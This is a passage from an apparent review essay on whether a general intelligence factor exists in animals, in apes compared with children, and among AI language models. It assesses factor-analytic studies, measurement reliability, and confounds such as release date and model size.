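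Small samples also inflate the share of variance that the first component explains. Among 22 animals, unrelated tests will correlate somewhat by chance, and the first component picks up those correlations. With six such tests, it would typically explain around 30% of the variance. Researchers can detect this with parallel analysis, which shuffles each test's scores among the animals many times and checks whether the real first component explains more variance than nearly all the shuffled ones. van Horik and colleagues did this, but many earlier studies didn't, so when those studies report that one factor explains a third of the variance, the positive manifold may be weak or absent. The results from 241 mice are therefore much better evidence of a general factor than those from 22 pigeons, although the percentages are similar.

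### Whether noisy tests hide stronger correlations

Defenders of a general factor in animals can reply, as Spearman did about tests of people, that unreliable measurement has lowered the correlations. A monkey may miss a trial because of a noise in the corridor, for example. In *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues (2018) used 44 studies of 25 species to measure how consistently individual animals perform. Repeatability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals. It averaged between 0.15 and 0.28, depending on the analysis and on whether the animals repeated the same task or did different tasks meant to measure the same ability.

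Spearman's correction estimates how much low repeatability could weaken the correlation between tests. Two tests with a repeatability of 0.28 that correlate at 0.185 have a corrected correlation of 0.185/√(0.28 × 0.28), or 0.66, which is higher than most correlations between human tests. If the repeatability is 0.15, the result is 1.23, which is impossible for a correlation. The lower end of Poirier's interval, with a repeatability of 0.28, gives 0.31. The true correlation between abilities could therefore be modest or very high.

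The higher figures are doubtful because the repeatabilities and correlations mostly come from different animals and tests, and researchers may have chosen more reliable tests for their batteries. Low repeatability is also not always due to random error, because a task is new to an animal only once. The pigeons' scores on the first two colour reversals were unrelated to their scores on the next three, which did correlate with one another, so practice seems to have changed what the task measured.

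More seriously, the correction removes only random error. If some animals are always hungrier or bolder than others, those differences also make their scores consistent and correlated. The correction would raise a correlation of 0.185 to 0.66 even if it came entirely from boldness. So unreliable tests are a good reason not to conclude that animals lack a general factor, but they don't show that one exists. Better evidence would come from giving a large group of animals each test more than once.

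### Learning, motivation and boldness

Most animal tests may measure the same thing, the ability to learn which cue leads to a reward. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* tested pheasants only on colour problems and found that one factor explained 36% of the variance, about as much as in batteries with more varied tasks. Such a factor might reflect how quickly animals form associations rather than a broader ability to reason.

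Simple associative learning is a poor measure of intelligence in people. In an early study, children's IQ was unrelated to how well they learnt which picture earned a reward. Harder tasks, such as learning ten pairs of unrelated words, do correlate with IQ. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that the simple tasks may be harder for animals than they look, since an animal that has never seen a touchscreen has to work out what matters. If so, even a general factor based on animals' associative learning could have something in common with the human one.

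Motivation is another possible explanation for a general factor. Female marmosets and tamarins tend to beat males at puzzles, but they are also keener on food, while the males spend more time watching for danger. When experimenters accounted for whether the males were paying attention, the difference disappeared. The pigeons' tasks all used the same box and the same grain, so a bird especially keen on grain would have had an advantage on every task.

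Boldness has received the most thorough study, in Matzel's mice. The team compared 43 mice's scores on the general factor with 21 other measures, including running speed, grip strength, balance and reactions to stress. The factor was unrelated to physical abilities, general activity or direct measures of fear, but mice with high scores explored more. An anti-anxiety drug made mice explore more without improving their learning, and so did earlier experience of new places. So exploring more doesn't seem to improve the scores directly, at least in the short term, though curious animals may still learn more over a lifetime. Few studies of other species have included controls like these, and studies of wild-caught animals may include mostly bold ones.

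### Criteria for general intelligence

*Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treats a common factor in dogs as just a statistical construct until other evidence shows what it measures. Burkart and colleagues take the same view and propose two sets of criteria. To meet the first, which is meant to rule out artefacts, researchers should use large samples and varied tasks, repeat the study on new animals, and control for motivation, anxiety and physical differences. They should not sort the tasks into domains in advance, or use tasks such as tool use, at which some animals may have had much more practice.

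The second set concerns whether the factor reflects reasoning and flexibility. The evidence in the table is what Burkart and colleagues could find for rodents in 2017:

| What the general factor should do | Evidence in mice and rats |
|---|---|
| Correlate with executive functions | Yes, most strongly with selective attention |
| Rise after training in executive functions, but not after other training | Yes, after working memory training in mice |
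| Correlate with brain size | Yes, in rats, some of which had small brains because of a drug given before birth |
| Show signs of past natural selection | None |
| Predict how well an animal applies a solution from one domain in another | Untested |
| Predict performance on very difficult problems | Yes, on a complex maze and on working out a new item's meaning by elimination |
| Predict success in real life | Untested |

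Mice meet enough of these criteria for their general factor to measure more than simple conditioning. However, most of the evidence comes from one research group, and some experiments used fewer than 30 animals. Researchers had hardly begun to collect such evidence for differences between individual primates.

Researchers have since made some progress on whether test scores are linked to success in real life. Claudia Fichtel and colleagues reported in 2023 that wild grey mouse lemurs with better scores on four cognitive tests lived longer. Heavier lemurs and more exploratory ones also lived longer, although the exploratory ones tended to do worse on the tests. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports a link in another wild species. Among 21 male bowerbirds, those with higher general scores mated more, but a study of 11 males found no such relationship.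 A link between test scores and survival doesn't show that the scores measure intelligence, since healthy animals may both learn better and live longer.

### Objections from other researchers

In one of the commentaries printed with the article by Burkart and colleagues, Ruben Arslan and three colleagues argued that health could explain the general factor. Every animal carries some harmful mutations, and those with more may have slightly worse brains and bodies all round. That would make abilities correlate even if each one depended on a separate module. They concluded that researchers should start by assuming a weak positive correlation, not zero. An average correlation of 0.185 might be no more than that. To find out, researchers would need to compare the correlations among cognitive tests with the correlations between those tests and traits such as health and size.

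Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina objected that Burkart and colleagues used "domain-general" for several different things, including flexible behaviour, learning and reasoning. These abilities don't always go together. In grackles and New Caledonian crows, flexibility seems to be independent of both innovation and problem-solving. If so, one explanation may not fit everything the term covers. Howard Gardner would drop the concept of general intelligence and compare species by their strongest and weakest abilities.

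Arslan's group also objected that nobody had yet shown, with enough animals and suitable methods, that any species lacks a general factor. Without such a result, correlated scores might be a feature of any brain. In 2022 Mélisande Aellen, Burkart and Redouan Bshary reported a candidate, the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger fish and is known for its sophisticated social behaviour. Wild-caught cleaner fish showed no sign of a general factor on tasks unrelated to their normal life, and their scores on a more natural feeding task correlated negatively or not at all with their scores on the other tasks. Aellen and colleagues suggested that a general factor may require a brain above a certain size. But noisy tests could hide a general factor in fish as easily as in pheasants, so the strength of this evidence depends on how reliable the tests were.

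## Comparing species with one another, and apes with children

Tests of mice can show that some mice are better all-round problem-solvers than others, but not that monkeys are better than mice. To compare species, researchers use each species' average scores. If species that do well on one task also tend to do well on others, their averages yield a species-level general factor. Researchers calculate it as they would within one population, but treat each species as one subject.

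### Why one factor does not imply the other

Suppose three species take a memory test and a tool-use test. Species A averages 20 on both tests, B averages 50 and C averages 80, but within each species an animal's memory score is unrelated to its tool-use score. The averages correlate perfectly, so there is a general factor at the species level, although there is none within any species. Now suppose instead that A averages 80 for memory and 20 for tool use, B averages 50 for both, and C averages 20 for memory and 80 for tool use. If the animals with better memories in each species are also better with tools, every species has a general factor, but the correlation between the species averages is −1.

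Burkart and colleagues describe how each mismatch could arise in real animals. Species might happen to accumulate modules, so that one has a module for remembering places, a second also has one for using tools, and a third has both and one for deceiving rivals. The third species would then beat the others overall without any general ability. Burkart and colleagues doubt this, partly because they would not expect such a pattern to correlate with brain size, though extra modules would presumably need extra brain tissue. They think it more likely that studies of single species have been too small to detect a general factor. The opposite mismatch could arise if only a few of the species have a general factor, or if all of them are so close in general ability that their specialisations hide the differences. That may be why Federica Amici and colleagues found neither kind of factor when they analysed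 17 tasks in 99 apes and monkeys from seven species, four of them great apes.

The percentage of variance that a general factor explains cannot be compared between studies of different species and studies of individuals within one species. Each species' score is an average over many animals, which removes much of the chance error, and lemurs and gorillas differ from each other far more than two gorillas do. A species-level factor will therefore usually explain more variance, even if general ability matters no more between species than within one.

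### Experiments and field reports

In 2006 Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson combined published experiments on 24 kinds of primate. The nine types of experiment included reaching around barriers, using tools, picking the odd one out and remembering where food was. According to Burkart and colleagues, a single dimension correctly predicted 85% of the species' rankings. The great apes ranked highest, and a follow-up study found that the ranking correlated closely with brain size. However, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) caution in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* that many experiments compared highly trained apes with inexperienced monkeys.

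*The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) compared species by counting published reports of their behaviour instead of using laboratory tests. The team searched more than 4,000 articles from 75 years of research for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools or extracting hidden food, and took reports of deception from an existing collection. Because scientists study some species much more than others, the team adjusted the counts for the number of articles on each species.

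Across 62 species, all ten correlations between the five measures were positive, from 0.51 to 0.74. The first principal component explained 65% of the variance, with loadings from 0.74 for deception to 0.88 for tool use. Leaving out the great apes made little difference, so observers' readiness to see intelligence in apes does not explain the result. Closely related species inherit many of the same traits, so they are not fully independent evidence. But when the team analysed evolutionary changes instead of living species, one component still explained 53% of the variance, so shared ancestry does not explain all of the result.

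Species' scores on this component correlated at 0.6 with Deaner's laboratory ranking, although only 18 cases had both measures. The scores also correlated with the absolute size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and with two of three measures of relative brain size, including the ratio of the neocortex to the rest of the brain. Apes scored highest on average, but some monkeys, namely capuchins, baboons and macaques, also scored well. Reader and colleagues take this as a sign that high general ability evolved at least four times.

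The agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that some primates solve a wider range of problems than others, but weaker evidence about why. Several of the measures may reflect one way of life, since an animal that eats nuts and buried insects has more use for tools than one that eats leaves. Reader and colleagues accept that separate modules could have evolved together, and that their data leave out spatial memory. They also warn against equating their component with the human general factor, because it comes from differences between species rather than within one.

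### Self-control and brain size

*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes how Evan MacLean and colleagues tried in 2014 to compare species directly by giving 567 animals of 36 species the same two tasks. In one, the animals learnt to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, and then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of bumping into its wall. The other was the A-not-B task that the tamarins had done, in which food moves from its usual place to a new one. Absolute brain volume best predicted a species' success, and the size of its social groups did not strongly predict it.

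The link with brain size does not hold in all animals. A 2025 re-analysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, notes that the link was statistically significant in monkeys and apes but not in other mammals. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds did as well as great apes on the cylinder task, despite having much smaller brains. It also criticises MacLean's A-not-B task, which gave each animal a single trial. The task counted animals as failing to control a habit if they searched a middle container that had never held food, although they had no habit of looking there.

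Parrots did poorly on both of MacLean's tasks, but *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) describes a grey parrot named Griffin that sometimes waited up to 15 minutes for more cashews. Waiting for a better reward and reaching around a transparent wall both involve holding back, but an animal can evidently be good at one and bad at the other. MacLean's results are therefore better evidence about performance on those two tasks than about self-control in general.

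### Macphail and the ecological view

The British psychologist Euan Macphail proposed in 1982 that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intellect at all. He had reviewed experiments on fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and thought that "contextual variables" could explain the apparent differences. A turtle might learn more slowly than a rat because it was less hungry, saw the signals less clearly or found the lever harder to press. Macphail later argued that every vertebrate needs to learn which events cause which, and that this need is much the same in any habitat. He thought humans were different because of language.

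Macphail's hypothesis is hard to refute, because one can always suggest another contextual variable. Some of these variables matter even among primates. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, note that many lemurs see red and green poorly and are less skilful with their hands than monkeys, and that marmosets have claws. But contextual variables could explain the species-level general factor in primates only if they favoured roughly the same species in nine kinds of experiment and in the wild. That seems unlikely, so Macphail was probably wrong about primates, though the evidence on more distantly related species is less clear.

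The ecological view, almost the opposite of Macphail's, holds that species do differ and that each excels at the problems of its own way of life, as homing pigeons do at navigation. Amici and colleagues found some support for it in tests of holding back a response. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and spider monkeys, which live in groups that often split up and come together again, did better than gorillas, capuchins and macaques, which live in more stable groups. Spider monkeys did better than gorillas despite having smaller brains.

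The ecological view is compatible with a species-level general factor if each explains only part of the variation between species. In Reader's data, one component left 35% of the variance unexplained, and some of that could come from specialisations. Testing species on several kinds of problem can show how consistently they rank across tasks.

### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

The most widely used battery of this kind is the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007) gave its 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre and 105 German children aged two and a half. Testing took three to five hours per subject, spread over several days. The first ten tasks in the table are about the physical world and the last six are about other individuals. Scores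 are percentages of correct responses.

| Task | What the subject had to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | Remember which cups held rewards | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | Work out where a reward had gone after an unseen move | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | Follow a reward on a turning tray | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Follow a cup that changed places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
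| Relative numbers | Choose the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition | Choose the larger amount after seeing more added | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | Infer from a rattle where the reward was | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Infer from a bump where the reward was | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use | Reach a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Choose a tool that would work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
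| Social learning | Copy a way of getting at a reward | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Find a reward from a person's look, gesture or marker | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing | Show a person which cup held the reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | Make a request where the person could see it | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Gaze following | Look where a person was looking | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | Infer which cup a person was trying to open | 85 | 59 | 56 |

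The team wanted to test the cultural intelligence hypothesis. This is the idea that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with one another, and that children use these skills to acquire most of what makes adults so capable. If this is right, children too young for school should do better than apes on social tasks but not on physical ones. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should do better on both kinds of task.

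The averages fit the cultural hypothesis. Children and chimpanzees both scored 68% on the physical tasks, and orangutans scored 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. But despite their equal physical averages, the children did significantly better than the chimpanzees on four of the ten physical tasks and significantly worse on three. Without tool use, which consisted of only one trial, the children would have been about five points ahead on the physical tasks. The social gap is more robust. Leaving out social learning, where the gap was widest, would reduce it from 38 points to about 20.

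Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a different battery of tests could have produced different results. As another explanation for the pattern, they suggest that humans may have evolved a better understanding of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The children did especially well when they had to infer something they could not see, such as what was making a noise or what a person intended.

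Burkart and colleagues favour a broader version of the cultural hypothesis that also applies to other animals. An animal that watches others still has to practise what it has seen, so natural selection for social learning should also improve individual learning. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes how this could become a cycle: social learning favours larger brains and a longer youth, which then allow more social learning. Reader's finding that social learning loaded at 0.82 on the species-level component fits this version well.

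In 2010 Herrmann's team analysed how scores on 15 of the tasks correlated within each species. The chimpanzees' scores formed two factors, one for spatial tasks and one for a mix of physical and social tasks. The children's scores formed three factors, one each for spatial tasks, other physical tasks and social tasks. According to Burkart and colleagues, neither group had a general factor. Since broader tests of children nearly always produce one, the battery may not be good at measuring individual differences. Some of its tasks had only a few trials, and on others nearly everyone got similar scores. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues found a general factor in 99 other chimpanzees, using 13 of the tasks and a method that did not sort them into groups in advance.

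### Monkeys, lemurs and birds on the same battery

Schmitt and colleagues gave the battery to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons. The monkeys did about as well as the apes overall. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only on spatial tasks and tool use, and on none of the social tasks.

Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, tested three lemur species and compared them with the apes and monkeys. The lemurs did worse overall on the physical tasks but about as well on the social ones. The lemur species did not differ significantly from one another, although a ruffed lemur's brain is about 20 times the size of a mouse lemur's. Mouse lemurs have a brain volume of 1.6 cubic centimetres, compared with 368 for chimpanzees, but scored 66% at choosing the larger amount, the same as the chimpanzees tested in 2007.

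These results fit poorly with a species-level general factor that rises with brain size, but they do not refute it. The samples of monkeys and mouse lemurs were small, so only large differences would have been clear. The comparison with other primates also left out tool use and social learning, because only one lemur solved the tool task and none solved the social learning task. Leaving out social learning made little difference to the comparison with apes, which had hardly solved that task either, but leaving out tool use removed a task that chimpanzees had solved 74% of the time.

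Birds have produced conflicting results. In 2019 Anastasia Krasheninnikova and colleagues adapted the battery for four species of parrot, which scored close to chance on most of it. The following year, Simone Pika and colleagues reported that eight hand-raised ravens had done about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans. Ravens may be much more able than parrots, but it is at least as likely that a battery designed for animals with hands, using cups on a table, does not show what parrots can do. Grey parrots and three species of macaw, the kinds that did badly on the battery, have also learnt to give up a snack for a token that they could exchange for a better one.

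### Executive functions in preschoolers and chimpanzees

In *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022) measured inhibition, working memory and shifting, which means moving attention from one rule or feature to another. They used three tasks for each ability because a single task can be misleading. None of the tasks needed spoken instructions. In the inhibition tasks, for example, subjects had to choose a closed container over a transparent one with a reward they could see but not reach. The team analysed data from 185 Scottish children aged three to six and 55 chimpanzees in sanctuaries in Kenya and Uganda.

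Most of the correlations were positive in the children, as in a positive manifold, but not in the chimpanzees. All the correlations were low or moderate. Tasks meant to measure the same ability did not form a factor of their own in either species. After the team dropped the tasks least suitable for the analysis, one shared factor explained 16% of the variance in the children and 19% in the chimpanzees. Models with one, two and three factors fitted about equally well.

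These results don't establish that children have a general factor and chimpanzees lack one. Suppose that every pair of tasks had a true correlation of 0.1 in both species. In a sample of 55, nearly a quarter of the correlations would be negative by chance, compared with about one in eleven in a sample of 185 with no missing scores. Völter and colleagues say that the chimpanzee estimates are probably unstable, and present the two species side by side without comparing them directly. The children's data were also incomplete, because the pandemic stopped the testing and only 95 children had valid scores on all nine tasks.

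### The critique of ape–child comparisons

Unless the children and apes tested were alike in other relevant ways, a gap between their scores does not show that humans evolved better social skills. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue that the groups were not alike. Their title refers to Gould's book on intelligence testing, which described how the psychologist Carl Brigham attributed recent immigrants' low scores on US Army tests to their ancestry instead of their unfamiliarity with English and American customs. Leavens and colleagues see the same mistake in nine comparisons of apes with children, including the one by Herrmann and colleagues.

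Much of their argument is about rearing. Unlike most captive apes, children have had people pointing things out to them for most of their lives. In one of the nine studies, the children beat the apes at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. But the apes' average concealed the results of two, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika, who had grown up in human surroundings and did about as well as the children.

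In 2011, Jamie Russell and colleagues gave the battery to apes with different upbringings, and those that had grown up communicating closely with people did better on the social tasks. The evidence on the other side comes from apes raised without their mothers. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014) found that orphaned apes in sanctuaries did no worse than apes raised by their mothers, and Hopkins and colleagues found no difference between mother-raised and nursery-raised chimpanzees. These comparisons are less relevant and don't really answer Leavens and colleagues, because a mother chimpanzee doesn't teach her infant what human pointing means.

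The groups also differed in preparation and recruitment. The children were mostly recruited through advertisements their parents answered, while the apes were those available at a zoo or sanctuary. One study accepted only infants who already pointed, but did not select its apes this way.

Testing conditions differed too. Only the apes were in cages, and research on dogs suggests that barriers can lower performance. In another of the nine studies, children had to ask for toys less than two metres away, and about half pointed from where they were. The apes had to ask for food six metres away, and all of them went closer before gesturing. When Leavens and colleagues put food at a distance more like that of the children's toys, about half of 166 chimpanzees also gestured from where they were.

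Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. The children they tested also sat behind a transparent window, and were shyer than the apes in a separate test of temperament. Bolder apes did better on the physical tasks but not on the social ones, so nervousness probably doesn't explain the social gap. Herrmann and colleagues also found no evidence in earlier studies that apes do better on social tasks with another ape than with a person. However, Schubiger and colleagues cite an experiment in which chimpanzees found hidden food more easily when a person was competing for it than when the person was trying to help. Tests with a helpful person may therefore underestimate what chimpanzees understand about others.

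The children and apes also differed in age. The children were about two and a half, and the apes were between 3 and 21. The earlier study by Wobber and colleagues is a good answer to this objection because it compared 48 children aged two to four with more than 40 chimpanzees and bonobos of about the same ages. At two, the children were ahead on the social tasks but level with the apes on the physical ones. By four, they were ahead on both. The cultural hypothesis predicts this order, although a general advantage that took longer to show in physical tasks would produce a similar pattern.

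Leavens and colleagues are right that the 2007 comparison cannot separate evolution from upbringing, but it doesn't follow that upbringing explains the whole gap. In the 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee named Gua with their baby son for nine months. Gua was ahead of him on several early tests but never learnt to speak. Children also learn to follow pointing without special training, and this readiness to learn may have evolved.

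### Equal scores and unequal abilities

The dispute is about whether the battery has measurement invariance. Suppose that a child and a chimpanzee are equally good at working out what other individuals mean. An invariant test should give them the same score on average, even if the child has seen more pointing.

On the comprehension task, the children scored 84% and the chimpanzees 63%. With two cups to choose from, a subject that understood nothing would still score 50%. If subjects guessed whenever they did not understand, the children understood 68% of the trials and the chimpanzees 26%. But if 95% of the children and only 40% of the chimpanzees had enough experience with people to use such signals at all, those children would have understood 72% of the trials and those chimpanzees 65%. The scores are therefore compatible with either a large or a very small difference in ability, depending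 on how many subjects had that experience, which nobody measured.

A test can also measure different abilities in different species. On the intentions task, ring-tailed lemurs scored 84%, children 85% and chimpanzees 59%. The lemurs may have chosen the cup that the person had been touching, since they probably do not understand human intentions better than chimpanzees do. If so, the task measured attention to hands in lemurs and perhaps understanding of a goal in children.

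Völter and colleagues found a similar problem with one of their memory tasks. Subjects had to remember where a reward was while doing something else, which should have made remembering harder. The distraction lowered the children's scores from 94% to 77%, but the chimpanzees scored 63% without it and 65% with it. Something other than the interference the task was meant to create apparently limited the chimpanzees' performance.

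When psychologists compare groups of people, they check whether the tests form the same factors in each group, whether each test has the same loadings and whether people with equal ability get equal scores. Herrmann's battery failed the first check because its factors differed between children and chimpanzees, although the tasks may have been too unreliable to test this properly. The later checks usually need hundreds of subjects in each group, more than most ape researchers can recruit. Researchers could instead vary the conditions for one species at a time, as Leavens and colleagues did with distance, and see which changes affect the scores. Until they do, they should be as cautious about equal scores as about unequal ones. For example, children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical tasks, but this does not show that they understand the physical world equally well.

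## The general factor among AI systems

To look for a general factor among AI systems, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. They score each model on every benchmark, then correlate the benchmarks across models. The battery might include MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (simple arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). If scores on all the benchmarks correlate positively, so that, for example, the models that know most about law and chemistry also write the best programs, the benchmarks form a positive manifold, which yields an AI general factor.

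Models are peculiar subjects, however, and some of their peculiarities can produce correlations on their own.

### Models as subjects

Krakauer points out that developers design each AI model to beat the last, so early models do badly at everything and late ones do well. Suppose that among models released in the same year, scores on two benchmarks are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 10 points, but the average on each rises by 15 points a year. Across equal numbers of models from four successive years, the two sets of scores will correlate at 0.74. A psychologist who pooled children of different ages would get inflated correlations for the same reason, because older children both know more words and do harder sums.

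Many models are also closely related. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and notes that many entries are merges, compressed versions or further-trained copies of a few base models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the leaderboard had 4,576 models but only 64 architectures when it closed in March 2025. These models therefore provide much less information than the same number of unrelated people would.

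Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of internet text, so different models have learnt many of the same things. Developers also know which benchmarks attract attention and can tailor their models to them. Companies may also release only the models that did well in their own tests, in which case weak or uneven models would be missing from the data.

### Three factors, then one

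Ryan Burnell and colleagues did the first factor analysis of this kind in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors were correlated, like the abilities Thurstone found in people, so a general factor could have explained the correlations. With so few models, the analysis fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

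In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They hoped to find separate abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model with those divisions fitted the data acceptably. The one that did fit had a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, and a general factor that had an average loading of 0.81 and explained 66% of the variance.

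Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor general achievement, not general intelligence. The benchmarks mostly tested what models had learnt from their training text, which is closer to crystallised ability than to fluid ability. Factor analysis can't settle which name is right. Spearman found a general factor in schoolboys' marks in classics and French, which measure achievement, and psychologists find much the same factor in scores on puzzles. Distinguishing achievement from intelligence in models would require tasks that they could not have learnt in advance.

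### How large the factor is

Most later studies have also found one dominant factor. Kearns used 19 language and reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only 19 of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses the company's July 2026 results, including those from four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of software tools.

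| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Explained by the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of variance |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Some come from factors and some from principal components, and those that measure shared variance leave out whatever is specific to one benchmark. The same model can also appear several times in Zhu's data, at different settings for how long it reasons before answering. Still, 79% on twelve benchmarks implies an average correlation of about 0.78. At that level, if one model does better than another on one benchmark, it will also do better on a second benchmark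 about 78% of the time. For two people taking two typical mental tests, the figure is 63%.

In another data set, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variance to the first factor and finds some support for two more. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds, so subject matter made surprisingly little difference.

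The models in these studies differ enormously, which raises the correlations between benchmarks, so these figures don't show that models have more general intelligence than people. A human sample might have to include both toddlers and professors to be as varied as some of these collections of models. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 across a whole sample because of one shared factor, they will correlate at only 0.5 among models with half the standard deviation on that factor.

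### Release date

Krakauer removed the trend over time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five main benchmarks. The distances still had an average correlation of 0.71 between benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%. A model that scores higher than expected for its release date on one benchmark therefore tends to do so on the others.

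Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date, which explained about half of the variance in models' scores on the general factor. In an analysis with three factors, removing the effect of date reduced the first factor's share of their common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 15 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. When Zhu kept only one row for each base model, the drop was 24 points. After the adjustment, parallel analysis still supported only one factor.

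The raw figure measures how models have improved over the years, and the adjusted one measures how they differ from their contemporaries, so neither is simply correct. Zhu notes that later models also have better training methods, so the adjustment removes real progress. If a new training method makes models better at law, chemistry and programming all at once, that is arguably good evidence of something general.

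Krakauer also claims in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has started to weaken. The first component of the five benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer thinks developers had begun to specialise after a period when they all trained ever larger models in the same way.

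Seven models are too few to show this. If two benchmarks truly correlated at 0.8, a sample of seven models could easily show a correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left the best models less room to differ.

There is even less evidence for the last part of the claim. From September 2024, companies released models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In Krakauer's data for this period, the first component of four benchmarks explained just 64% of the variance, and a second component seemed to separate deep reasoning from broad recall. But only four models had the necessary scores, and with four models and four benchmarks, unrelated scores would typically give a first component of around 60%. Krakauer accepts that the split is unconfirmed, and parallel analysis found no second factor in any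 of the groups large enough to test. Zhu's much larger and more recent sample, where the split should be easiest to see, has one dominant factor.

### Model size

A model's size is the number of its parameters, the internal values that developers adjust in training. Larger models do better on most tasks, and Kearns argues that studies of AI models have mistaken this effect for a general ability. In the leaderboard data, the 19 tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. After Kearns removed the effect of size, they correlated at 0.48. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. The correlation would have fallen by the same amount if size had explained about 31% of the variance in every task, because (0.64 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31) is 0.48.

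Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects five underlying capabilities, and the capabilities affect the scores along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The curve suits test scores, which can't fall much below guessing or rise above 100%. One factor had accounted for 72% of the shared variance in the ordinary analysis, but in the new one the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size.

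The results don't support such a strong conclusion. When Kearns used the curve but left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the factor didn't split because size was taken into account. The two largest factors also both rise with size. Even if nothing else linked them, this would make them correlate at about 0.46, and a general factor could be computed from that correlation, as it was from Thurstone's. Kearns's method predicted scores on unseen tasks better than the main alternative for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

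Hardy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same leaderboard. They analyzed models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks, allowing for a general factor and a specific factor for each benchmark. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 units on the general factor. The effect of size was between −0.08 and 0.13 on five of the specific factors, but 0.52 on the one for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends heavily on knowledge. The effect on the general factor was very consistent among models from different contributors. Size seems to raise scores mainly through whatever the benchmarks share.

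The disagreement is partly about whether size is a nuisance variable or a cause of general ability. Psychologists don't subtract the effect of brain size before they compute the general factor in people. If a larger network gives a model a capacity that many tasks need, removing the effect of size also removes part of that capacity from the measurement. Kearns is right that a general factor which rises with size adds little information beyond the parameter count. But size doesn't explain all of the correlation between tasks, which was still 0.48 after Kearns removed its effect.

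### What the first factor leaves out

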